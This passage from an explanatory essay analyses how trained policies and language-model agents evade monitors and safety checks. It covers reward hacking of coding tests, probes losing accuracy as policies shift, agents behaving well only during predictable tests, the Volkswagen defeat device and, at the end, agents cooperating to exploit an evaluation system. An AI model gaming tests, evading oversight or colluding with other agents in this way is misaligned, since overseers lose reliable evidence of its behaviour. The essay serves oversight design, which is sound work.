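This failure is more significant because the reward averages log probabilities, which gives a single firm objection a lot of weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the average reward is −1.16. Four evaluators at 50% would give a better reward, −0.69. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to satisfy all four evaluators, but it still found wrong solutions that most of them accepted. One of the evaluators was the policy itself, whose judgements could change during training, so the ensemble was less independent than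 four separate instruments.

Including the correct answer in a small share of the evaluator's prompts helped far more than adding three evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. They may also help because a policy that habitually writes persuasive wrong solutions loses reward whenever the evaluator can see the right answer. Both explanations fit the proof about shared error, since the known answers provide information that the panel lacks.

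### Random errors and errors that training can learn

Sensor failure rates treat errors as unpredictable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared such errors with those of real evaluators. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three environments with known loopholes, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The loopholes let the model gain reward by interfering with the tests of its own code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or inventing details in a biography.

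In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues penalized the policy whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a large language model used as a judge, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. They also simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the responses' true labels.

Most runs with the judge (86% accurate before training) or the probe (76%) still ended in reward hacking. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in suppressing hacking and in how well the model could program afterwards.

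Accuracy combines two kinds of error, so the rows below work out the incentives. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that runs and another 3 if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.55. Each flag subtracts 3 points. Wong and colleagues calculate the first row, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to the monitors' error rates before training.

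| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

On these figures, the judge should have discouraged hacking more than the 70% simulated monitor, because it seldom penalized honest work. It did no better in training because its error rates changed. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined for this, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and judges not used in the training also became less accurate on the same responses. The simulated monitors gave the policy no pattern to learn, because a response that escaped a flag once was no more likely to escape it the next time.

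The probe's result is harder to interpret because it missed half of the hacks from the start. The 70% simulated monitor is also a poor example of a good instrument, because hacking still earned more reward than honest work under it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that an evaluator's accuracy before training is a poor guide to the protection it gives during training. A comparison of four judges also supports this claim. GLM 5.1 had the lowest accuracy of the four before training, at 85%, yet the model trained against it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against the original judge.

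Unlike the reactor's sensors, probes measure the policy itself, so training can change what they measure. In runs with a probe penalty, the policy first exploited errors that the probe already had. Later its internal activity also shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. One run with a very sensitive probe showed no hacking, and the probe's alarms, all of them false, fell from about 60% of responses to almost none. When Wong and colleagues tested that probe on known hacks, however, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. Without that test, an engineer would have called the run a success.

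A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs did much better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same seeds, the probe prevented hacking entirely, and the policy's internal activity did not shift away from it. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the shift returned. Getting the same-seed result requires doing each training run twice, which few developers could afford for large runs.

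### How strong the penalty should be

A monitor has to affect the reward enough to make hacking unattractive. Wong and colleagues measured its influence as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. In the coding environment, they varied that ratio by changing the penalty size, the alarm threshold, and whether the penalty rose gradually with the monitor's score.

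Policies hacked less when the penalty had more influence (correlation −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties had no effect, because hacking still increased reward overall even when the monitor sometimes caught it. Greater influence also went with a larger shift in the policy's internal activity away from the probe, but this correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude), so penalty strength explains only a small part of the evasion.

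At the strongest setting, a gradual penalty of twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers that the monitor did not flag. Overall, only 12 of 670 training runs collapsed this way. The reactor could have a similar problem if its safety penalty outweighed everything else, since a controller that produces nothing might then score best.

Another option is to leave flagged responses out of training without penalizing them. This stopped the policy's internal activity from shifting away from the probe, but the policy could still exploit the probe's existing errors, and the method had no benefit when used with judges. Even with perfect labels, hacking emerged in four of ten runs. Filtering with these labels removed every successful hack but kept correct programs that also interfered with the tests, and training continued to reward them.

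Making honest work more rewarding also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, all ten runs on hard programming problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on an easier set. When hacking appeared on the easier problems, it came about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training time on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not just delay the hacking.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments, using more sensitive thresholds, easier problems and either a more capable judge or a probe that left out flagged responses. In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, where the original had no effect. The improved probe cut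 it by only nine points. It had caught 68% of invented biographies in the test data, but only about 30% of those the policy produced as hacking increased.

All of these runs used one monitor at a time and one small model, so they do not test redundancy directly, but they are relevant to choosing the members of an ensemble. An engineer would normally estimate ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors, before training. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that this estimate may no longer hold once a policy has learned which errors increase its reward.

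## Do self-tests catch saturation, drift and wear that an agent brings about?

Engineers estimate diagnostic coverage (the share of the dangerous failure rate that self-tests detect) before a policy starts training, as they do the correlation between judges. The estimate describes faults that occur naturally, and a learned controller may produce a very different mix, so a value of 99% does not guarantee that few faults will go unnoticed.

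### How engineers calculate coverage

An analyst lists the ways an instrument can fail dangerously, gives each a rate, and estimates what share of each the self-tests detect. Coverage is λ_DD/λ_D, where λ_D is the total rate of dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of those the tests detect. The table shows this calculation for one of the reactor's thermocouples, using invented rates that total 10⁻⁶ per hour.

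| Dangerous fault | Failures per billion hours | Share detected | Detected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal lost | 600 | 100% | 600 |
| Signal outside its range | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Signal frozen | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| Reading low but plausible | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99% | 990 |

Undetected failures still occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. With yearly proof tests, they would disable the thermocouple for an average of about 23 minutes a year.

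If the controller learns to send cold feed past the thermocouple for a fifth of each day, the thermocouple will read low for about 1,750 hours a year. Its coverage is still 99%, because the calculation weights each fault by how often it occurs naturally, and no part of the thermocouple fails more often than before.

Changing the coverage does not necessarily change the protection either. If engineers removed the test for lost signals, coverage would fall to 39%, but the controller would gain nothing. If they added a test that caught nine in ten loose junctions, and loose junctions caused all the natural low readings, coverage would rise to 99.9%, but the cold feed would still work because it does not loosen the junction.

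Coverage also doesn't measure what happens after a test detects a fault. Hauge and colleagues point out that the benefit of detection depends on whether the fault shuts the plant down automatically or only raises an alarm for an operator to act on. If a self-test only raises an alarm during training, the policy's reward stays the same, and training can keep favouring the behaviour that triggers the alarm.

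### Saturation and the capped cost

The table of faults has no row for saturation, in which a working sensor stays at the end of its range. In the reactor, saturation caps the cost at 50 per step, however far the temperature rises above 250 °C. Here the sensors are accurate up to that limit:

| True temperature | Reading | Measured cost of ten steps | Cost without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 °C | 230 | 300 | 300 |
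| 250 °C | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 260 °C | 250 | 500 | 600 |
| 300 °C | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 400 °C | 250 | 500 | 2,000 |

Ten steps at 260 °C incur the same total penalty as ten steps at 400 °C, namely 500. If a policy earns more reward at higher temperatures, the penalty therefore gives it no incentive to stop at 260 °C.

The cap also distorts a limit on the total cost. Suppose designers allow a cost of 500 in a run of 100 steps, and each degree adds one point of output per step. A policy that stays at 205 °C reaches the limit and earns 500 points more than one that stays at 200 °C. If the temperature can change quickly enough, a policy can run for 90 steps at 200 °C and ten at 400 °C. Its measured cost is also 500, but it earns 2,000 extra points. The designers meant to tolerate slight overheating, but the cap lets a policy earn more from short bursts of extreme heat.

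Ordinary self-tests could miss three sensors saturated at 250. A range check may accept 250 as a valid reading, a rate-of-change check finds no sudden jump, and a comparison shows that all three sensors agree. But real sensors always differ slightly, so a check for readings that vary too little would detect the saturation.

Designers can also change how they calculate the cost. If the heater can reach at most 400 °C, they can treat every reading at the cap as 400 °C and assign that step a cost of 200. Ten steps at the cap then add up to 2,000, so the burst exceeds the limit.

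The closest experimental evidence comes from Opryshko and colleagues, whose simulated robot learned to favour speeds at which an overloaded motion sensor gave it a false bonus. The researchers had built both the fault and the bonus into the simulation.

### Two level gauges that misled their operators

Some instruments give lower readings as the true value rises past their range, which is more dangerous than staying at the maximum. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, when operators restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom. Operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours while the outlet valve was closed.

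| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of filling by the night shift | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid flowed out of the top of the tower. It escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m. and killed people in nearby trailers.

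*Instrumentation* (2007), a bulletin from the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), explains how such a reading can fall. It does not name the plant, but its account closely matches Texas City. The gauge measures the force on a displacer, a solid body that hangs in the liquid. While the liquid covers only part of the displacer, the force indicates the level. Once the liquid covers all of it, the force depends on the liquid's density instead, and heating lowers that density. If a fully covered displacer reads 100% in cold liquid and the density then falls by 20%, the reading drops to 80%, however much liquid is above it.

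A range check would have accepted every reading in the table, and the decline was too slow to look like a fault. The operator thought it was normal for the level to drop as the tower heated up. Other instruments could have shown that the transmitter was wrong, but a separate high-level switch failed to sound, and residue had made the sight glass, a window for viewing the level, unreadable. The transmitter's own high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. Operators were used to filling the tower past that alarm, because a low level could cut off the flow to the furnace and stop the startup.

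Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have revealed the problem. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving, though CSB concludes that probably nothing was leaving. Even the indicated difference of 15,900 barrels a day would raise the level in a tower of that size by about nine metres an hour, but the transmitter showed the level falling. The control room display did not give operators adequate information about the imbalance.

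No learned controller was involved, but one penalized for a high measured level could have reduced the penalty by draining the tower or, with the displacer covered, by heating the liquid. Heating is part of normal operation, so the controller would have tried it often during training.

On 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank kept filling, according to *Buncefield*, the account of the causes by the regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority. The gauge's three high-level alarms all relied on the stuck reading, so none sounded. An independent switch should have stopped the flow at a higher level, but it didn't work either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six.

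The periodic test that should have revealed a failed switch left the switch on the Buncefield tank unable to work. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* explains that staff test switches of this make by raising a lever or plate to simulate a high level. On the Buncefield tank, a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it.

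The stuck reading would have been normal for a tank that nobody was filling, so only a comparison with the incoming flow could expose it. The COMAH Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauge could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that the gauge already had an alarm for unexpected movement, but that staff had apparently not set it up correctly for this tank. Either way, the control room got no warning. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the manager in charge of operations did not know how often it failed.

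### Drift, fouling and wear

Instruments can also lose accuracy gradually. A sensor may drift as its materials age, deposits may foul it, or vibration may wear out its mounting. A controller's actions can speed up all three, although engineers usually treat them as natural ageing.

| Slow fault in the reactor | Action that could cause it | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Heat alters the metal in both thermocouples, so they read low | Running hot for long periods | Comparison with the infrared sensor |
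| Vapour leaves a film on the infrared sensor's window | Overheating or venting the liquid | Comparison with the thermocouples |
| Vibration loosens both thermocouples | Running the stirrer at a speed that shakes the vessel | Rate of change if they come loose suddenly, otherwise comparison with the infrared sensor |
| A crust inside the wall insulates all three sensors from the liquid | Feed mixtures or temperatures that favour deposits | None of the three checks |

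A range check misses saturation, drift and wear as long as the readings stay plausible. A rate-of-change check detects jumps, so it misses a thermocouple drifting by 0.05 degrees a day.

Comparing the sensors' readings works better but takes time. Under Lee and colleagues' method, the reactor's alarm sounds when a reading is more than 6.9 degrees from the average of the three. If both thermocouples read d degrees low and the infrared sensor is exact, the infrared reading is 2d/3 above the average. The alarm does not sound until d reaches about 10.4 degrees, which takes almost seven months at this rate. By then the controller can run the reactor ten degrees hotter for the same measured cost.

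A controller's behaviour can also change the failure rate. Hauge and colleagues separate random failures from damage caused by stress beyond the design limits, such as when a vibrating pump destroys a flow transmitter on the connected pipe. A controller that sets the pump's speed therefore influences how often the transmitter fails, and a failure rate taken from plants whose controllers put less stress on equipment would be too low.

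An agent is less likely to discover slow faults than fast ones during training, because it has to connect an action with a later reward. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for every step of delay. With one step a minute, a reward that comes a day later has about one two-millionth the weight of an immediate one. The reward from a fault that takes weeks to develop would have almost no influence on whether the agent learns the actions that cause it.

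Slow faults can still grow as a side effect. Training may favour running hot simply because it earns reward, while the heat gradually alters the thermocouples. As they read lower, the penalty for heat shrinks, and a controller that keeps learning in the plant can run even hotter. This argument is based on how training assigns credit, and no recorded case of a learned controller supports it.

### Tests on a known timetable

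A periodic test with an accurate instrument could catch both drift and saturation. But an agent that can predict the test can behave well during it and badly the rest of the time, and the best evidence for this comes from people.

The US Environmental Protection Agency allows many sites to measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before each year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, examined whether the air was worse on the other five days. Because the monitors were off on those days, Zou used satellite estimates of particle pollution from 2001 to 2013 for 10-kilometre squares around 1,193 sites.

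Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that followed the same timetable for pollutants without a legal standard. At sites that closed during the study, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared afterwards. These comparisons make it very unlikely that the gap is a coincidence.

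The gap grew with the pressure to meet the legal standard. It exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it was close to zero after months of clean air. If the same percentages apply at ground level, the monitors understated average pollution by about 1.3% overall and by 5.5% when the gap was 7%. These conversions are rough because the satellite observes the whole column of air, and only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m.

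Zou could not identify everyone who cut pollution on monitored days, but local governments probably played a part. On those days, they were 10% more likely to begin a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Measuring more often seemed to help. At sites that measured every third day, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

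An operator can also avoid a bad reading by switching the instrument off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found that one monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They also tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A safety cost that counts a missing reading as zero would reward the same behaviour in a learned controller.

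A learned controller can anticipate tests without a published calendar if its observations include a clock or some other sign that regularly precedes a test, such as a technician isolating a sensor. Suppose an accurate thermometer checks every sixth batch from the reactor. Running a batch hot earns an extra 1,000 points, and failing the check deducts 9,000. A controller that has learned the timetable can run five batches hot and the sixth cool, gaining 5,000 extra points per cycle. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the controller never fails the check.

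If each batch instead has an unpredictable one-in-six chance of a check, a hot batch earns 1,000 points but loses 1,500 on average in penalties. Running hot then lowers the controller's expected score, even though the number of checks is the same. With a penalty below 6,000 points, however, running hot would still raise the expected score. The checks must also be unpredictable in the simulator. If every training run uses the same sequence of random numbers, the checks fall on the same batches each time and the controller can learn which ones.

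### Testing a sensor with a secret signal

Engineers can also make the test unpredictable by adding small random disturbances to the plant and checking that the sensor responds to them. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this method, known as physical watermarking, to detect replay attacks, in which an intruder feeds recorded readings to the operators while interfering with the plant. The recording looks normal, but it cannot contain the response to random disturbances chosen after the recording was made.

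In the reactor, a separate device could add a small random change e to the controller's heater command at every step, where e is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The controller does not see e. A model of the plant predicts the next reading from the current one and the controller's command, without using e. The difference between the actual and the predicted reading is then

r = g×e + noise

where g is the number of degrees by which one unit of extra heat should raise the next reading. The monitor multiplies each r by the e that preceded it and averages the results over n steps. Since e² is always 1, this average should be close to g if the sensor responds properly. If the sensor is frozen or saturated, or if the readings come from a recording, the average should be close to zero.

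The noise determines how long the test takes. Suppose g is 1 degree and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The average over n steps then has a standard error of 4/√n degrees. If the alarm sounds whenever the average is below 0.5 degrees, a test of 100 steps is wrong about 11% of the time, whether the sensor is good or dead. A test of 400 steps is wrong about 0.6% of the time, but at one step a minute it takes almost seven hours.

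Doubling both the random signal and the alarm threshold would give the same accuracy in 100 steps, but the temperature would vary more. If 90% of any deviation carries over from one step to the next, the temperature has a standard deviation of 2.3 degrees with the smaller signal and 4.6 with the larger one. To keep the reactor's average temperature two standard deviations below its limit, engineers would have to lower it by 4.6 degrees for the smaller signal or 9.2 for the larger. At one point per degree, the test would reduce output by 4.6 or 9.2 points at every step.

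The method works well for some of the faults above. At 250 °C or above, the reactor's sensors would not respond to the extra heat. The stuck gauge at Buncefield would have failed a test that varied the flow into the tank. The covered displacer that CCPS describes would also fail such a test, because adding liquid above it no longer changes its reading.

But watermarking tests whether a reading moves with the true value, and a reading can do that while being wrong by a constant amount. If cold feed makes both thermocouples read 13 degrees low, they still pass if they rise by one degree whenever the reactor's temperature does. A thermocouple that has slowly drifted ten degrees low can pass in the same way. If the controller also loses reward when a test fails, training will favour ways of lowering the readings that don't change how they respond to the reactor's temperature.

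## Does it help to keep an instrument hidden from the agent?

Training can find ways around a test, even one with a secret signal, if failing it reduces the controller's reward. Engineers can avoid this with a held-out instrument, whose readings do not enter the policy's observations, reward or safety cost and do not end a run early. Because training does not use these readings, it cannot reinforce an action for lowering them.

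After each training run, a laboratory could test the reactor's product for a by-product that forms only above 200 °C. The controller would train on the three temperature sensors alone, and the engineers would use the laboratory's result to decide whether to install it. Chilling the thermocouples does not change the by-product. Some other action might, such as using a feed mixture that suppresses it, but training would not reinforce that action for its effect on the laboratory's result.

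### Checking against an instrument and training against it

Suppose 20% of training runs produce a controller that cheats by running hot while its sensors show a safe temperature. If a held-out check catches 90% of these and never rejects an honest controller, 100 runs leave 80 honest controllers and two cheats, so 2.4% of the accepted controllers cheat. The table also shows results for weaker and combined checks.

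| Held-out check | Accepted out of 100 | Cheats among them | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Catches 90% of cheats | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Catches 50% of cheats | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Two checks, each catching 90% independently | 80.2 | 0.2 | 0.25% |
| Two checks, the second catching half of what the first misses | 81 | 1 | 1.2% |

In every row, 20% of the runs cheat before the check, because the check does not affect training. If the engineers added the laboratory's result to the safety cost, fewer controllers might cheat, but the laboratory might also catch a smaller share of those that did.

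*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this distinction is fundamental. In its example, developers have a list of training ideas, each of which produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims they intended, 10% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The test is easy to evade, since a small change to any misaligned model that fails it would produce a misaligned model that passes.

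If the developers penalize failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance that the model is aligned to stay near 10%, because training will make detectable misalignment undetectable. If they test only finished models, discard those that fail and try another idea, the chance rises to 50%, because nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of every 100 tested. He concedes that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50% figure follows from the assumptions.

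He compares the two strategies to two ways of giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase and pays the first person who can. That person probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so people who don't speak French look up the translation before they reach him.

Discarding models is expensive. Only 18% pass in MacDermott's example, so developers would train an average of five to six models for each one they accept. He also notes that the method achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of accepted models are aligned.

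One commenter objected that the ideas on the list probably succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that 20% of models are aligned if it is easy and none are if it is hard. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually accept one even in the hard case, so the model they accept has only a 35% chance of being aligned. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only a 19% chance. Developers should therefore consider how many models they rejected when they judge the one that passed.

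*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the sharp division between the two uses. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment, and that some measures do more good in training than in reserve. This is possible with the figures in the table. If training against the laboratory's result cut cheating from 20% of runs to 2%, but the remaining cheats always escaped detection, 2% of accepted controllers would cheat, slightly less than the 2.4% from holding the check out. But the engineers could not distinguish this success from a failure in which 20% still cheated and the laboratory missed them all.

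*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training against a monitor worked. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on programming problems and penalized it when a monitor of its internal activity detected a shortcut, such as rewriting a test. For labelling and evaluation, they used twelve additional test cases per problem that neither the model nor the monitor received. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that used a shortcut fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the model changed.

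A held-out check alone could not have achieved this. If 85% of passing solutions are cheats and a later check removes 90% of those, 36% of the remaining solutions are still cheats. Jiang and colleagues' monitor probably succeeded where most of Wong and colleagues' probes failed because it was trained on 133,009 labelled attempts by the same model at the same kind of task, including failed shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues' work supports training against a good monitor while keeping other evidence in reserve to measure the result. The reserved evidence also had gaps. In 150 recorded runs, the model took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

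### When the hidden instrument has the same blind spot

Training against one instrument can make a hidden one less accurate if the behaviour that misleads the first also misleads the second. Wong and colleagues tested this in their coding environment. In three runs, they penalized the policy using one judge, Qwen3 235B, then used three other judges to assess the same responses.

| Judge | Used in training? | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
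|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | −43% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | No | −30% | −48% to −12% |

The held-out judges lost 70% to 80% as much accuracy as the judge used in training. The intervals are wide, but none includes zero. Wong and colleagues caution that the result may be an artefact of weak judges or poor prompting. All four judges also used the same prompt, so they had more in common than one would expect of judges from different developers.

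The responses contain some signs of how this happened. The share of cheating responses with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% when training penalized responses the judge flagged. The share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Both features are likely to mislead a judge that takes explanations at face value, no matter who developed the judge. However, each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so no single feature explains much of the loss.

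Part of the fall could also come from a change in the mix of responses. The original judge was much better at clearing honest answers than at catching hacks, so its accuracy on a set of almost entirely hacks would be about 67% instead of 86%, even if the hacks had not become more persuasive. This could account for up to about half of that judge's loss. The comparison still gives reason to doubt that a hidden judge keeps the accuracy it had before training. If a check's catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, the share of accepted controllers that cheat would rise from 2.4% to 9.1%.

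A separate measurement did expose the problem with emissions tests on Volkswagen's diesel cars. For US certification, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable analysers, along with laboratory results for two of them.

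| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, relative to the limit | Result of the laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times | About two-fifths of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

The researchers' scanning tool showed no faults in any of the cars before the tests. The engines were also warm on the road, so cold starts could not explain the high emissions. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test.

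The portable analyser measured the same gases as the laboratory, but it succeeded because it measured them in ordinary driving, where nothing triggered the software to turn on the full controls. The three hidden judges, by contrast, read the same text that had misled the first one. An instrument can add protection even if it uses a familiar principle, provided it observes the system in conditions that the agent has not learned to exploit. Those conditions need to vary. On a journey of nearly 4,000 km, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway at a steady speed, so a short test there could have missed the problem.

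Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, and nothing trained the cars against the portable analyser. If road measurements had counted towards certification from the start, manufacturers would have had an incentive to defeat them too.

### What repeated checks give away

Engineers usually act on a hidden instrument's readings even if the policy never receives them. When a policy fails the instrument's check, they change a setting, train again and check again. Information about the instrument then reaches training through their decisions.

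Statisticians and machine learning researchers have the same problem with a holdout set, the data they set aside to test a model after training. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how this can happen in public competitions, where entrants submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and resubmit it. Their scores can keep rising long after the models have stopped improving, because the changes fit accidental features of the hidden data.

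Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label of plus or minus one, so no rule can predict the labels more than half the time. Their simulated analyst selected 500 of the numbers whose chance correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined them into one rule. The rule scored over 63% on the holdout set and 50% on fresh data.

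Very small chance correlations are enough to produce that score. With 10,000 examples, they are typically about 0.01 in size. If the chosen numbers have an average correlation of 0.015 with the holdout labels, 500 of them together move the rule's score √500 × 0.015, or 0.34 standard deviations, towards the right answer, which gives an accuracy of 63%.

For the reactor, the hidden data could be n test scenarios drawn at random from the conditions the plant will meet. The engineers want to know in what share of them a controller overheats. If they choose a controller without consulting the scenarios, the probability that the measured share is more than τ below the true one is at most e^(−2τ²n). If they have already received k answers of "pass" or "fail", those answers could have led them to any of 2^k final controllers. The probability that the scenarios flatter the final controller by more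 than τ is then at most

2^k × e^(−2τ²n)

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version, in which k measures how much the answers reveal about the hidden data. The table gives the limit for an error of five percentage points (τ = 0.05).

| Hidden scenarios | No earlier answers | After 10 pass/fail answers | After 20 pass/fail answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
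| 2,000 | 0.005% | 4.6% | No guarantee |
| 4,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

Each further answer requires about 139 more scenarios to keep the same guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and engineers who make sensible changes for other reasons will normally use up a hidden set more slowly.

An exact percentage reveals more than a pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues show that adding random noise to each reported percentage greatly extends the life of a holdout set. Without noise, the amount of data needed for m questions can grow in proportion to m when each question depends on earlier answers. With noise, it grows roughly as

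√m × (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2)

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, a set ten times larger therefore supports a hundred times as many questions. Noise helps because a single scenario changes the measured share by only 1/n, so noise larger than that hides any one scenario's contribution but leaves a large real difference between two controllers visible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method can answer many more than n² arbitrary questions of this kind.

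Dwork and colleagues do better with a method called Thresholdout, which reveals the holdout result only when needed. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, say within four percentage points, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ more, it returns the holdout result with noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it returns no more results. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the training result is badly wrong fewer than about n² times. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, although the researchers used less cautious settings than their proof requires.

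These guarantees cover only errors caused by the chance selection of hidden scenarios. Engineers with a simulator could avoid that problem by drawing new scenarios for every check, but they would still be selecting for the instrument's own errors. In the earlier example, 12 of 100 trained policies passed the check, including two in its blind spot. If another setting produces eight safe policies and seven in the blind spot, 15 pass, so engineers who keep the setting with the higher pass rate choose the new one. The dangerous share of passing policies then rises from 17% to 47%. Noise and fresh scenarios cannot prevent this, because both pass rates are accurate.

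### When an agent recognizes or investigates the check

Volkswagen's software defeated the emissions test without access to the laboratory's readings. Popular Science's *EPA announces more testing to catch cheaters like Volkswagen* reports that the software detected a test from clues such as the surrounding temperature and the position of the steering wheel. An agent can detect a hidden instrument in the same way if the instrument changes anything the agent observes.

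An agent can often evade a hidden test even if it has only an imperfect clue to when the test is happening. Suppose the laboratory samples 10% of a reactor's batches, and opening the sampling valve usually causes a small dip in pressure. The dip appears in 90% of the sampled batches and, for other reasons, in 10% of the rest. A controller that runs cool after a dip and hot otherwise will run hot in 82% of all batches, but the laboratory will find overheating in only 10% of the batches it tests.

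Training would not normally teach a controller this habit if the laboratory's results never affected its reward. The habit is harder to rule out in an agent that brings knowledge from elsewhere. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test procedure, and an agent built on a language model may have read about similar tests or have access to documents that describe this one. It may also search for information about the test.

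In July 2026, OpenAI was running a series of cybersecurity tests on its agents, which are language models that carry out computer tasks autonomously. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible, and that the agents found ways to cheat and tried to get an automated evaluation system to accept the results. About 1,200 agents cooperated, delegating work to each other to learn more about how to exploit that system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent report on the incident in August 2026.

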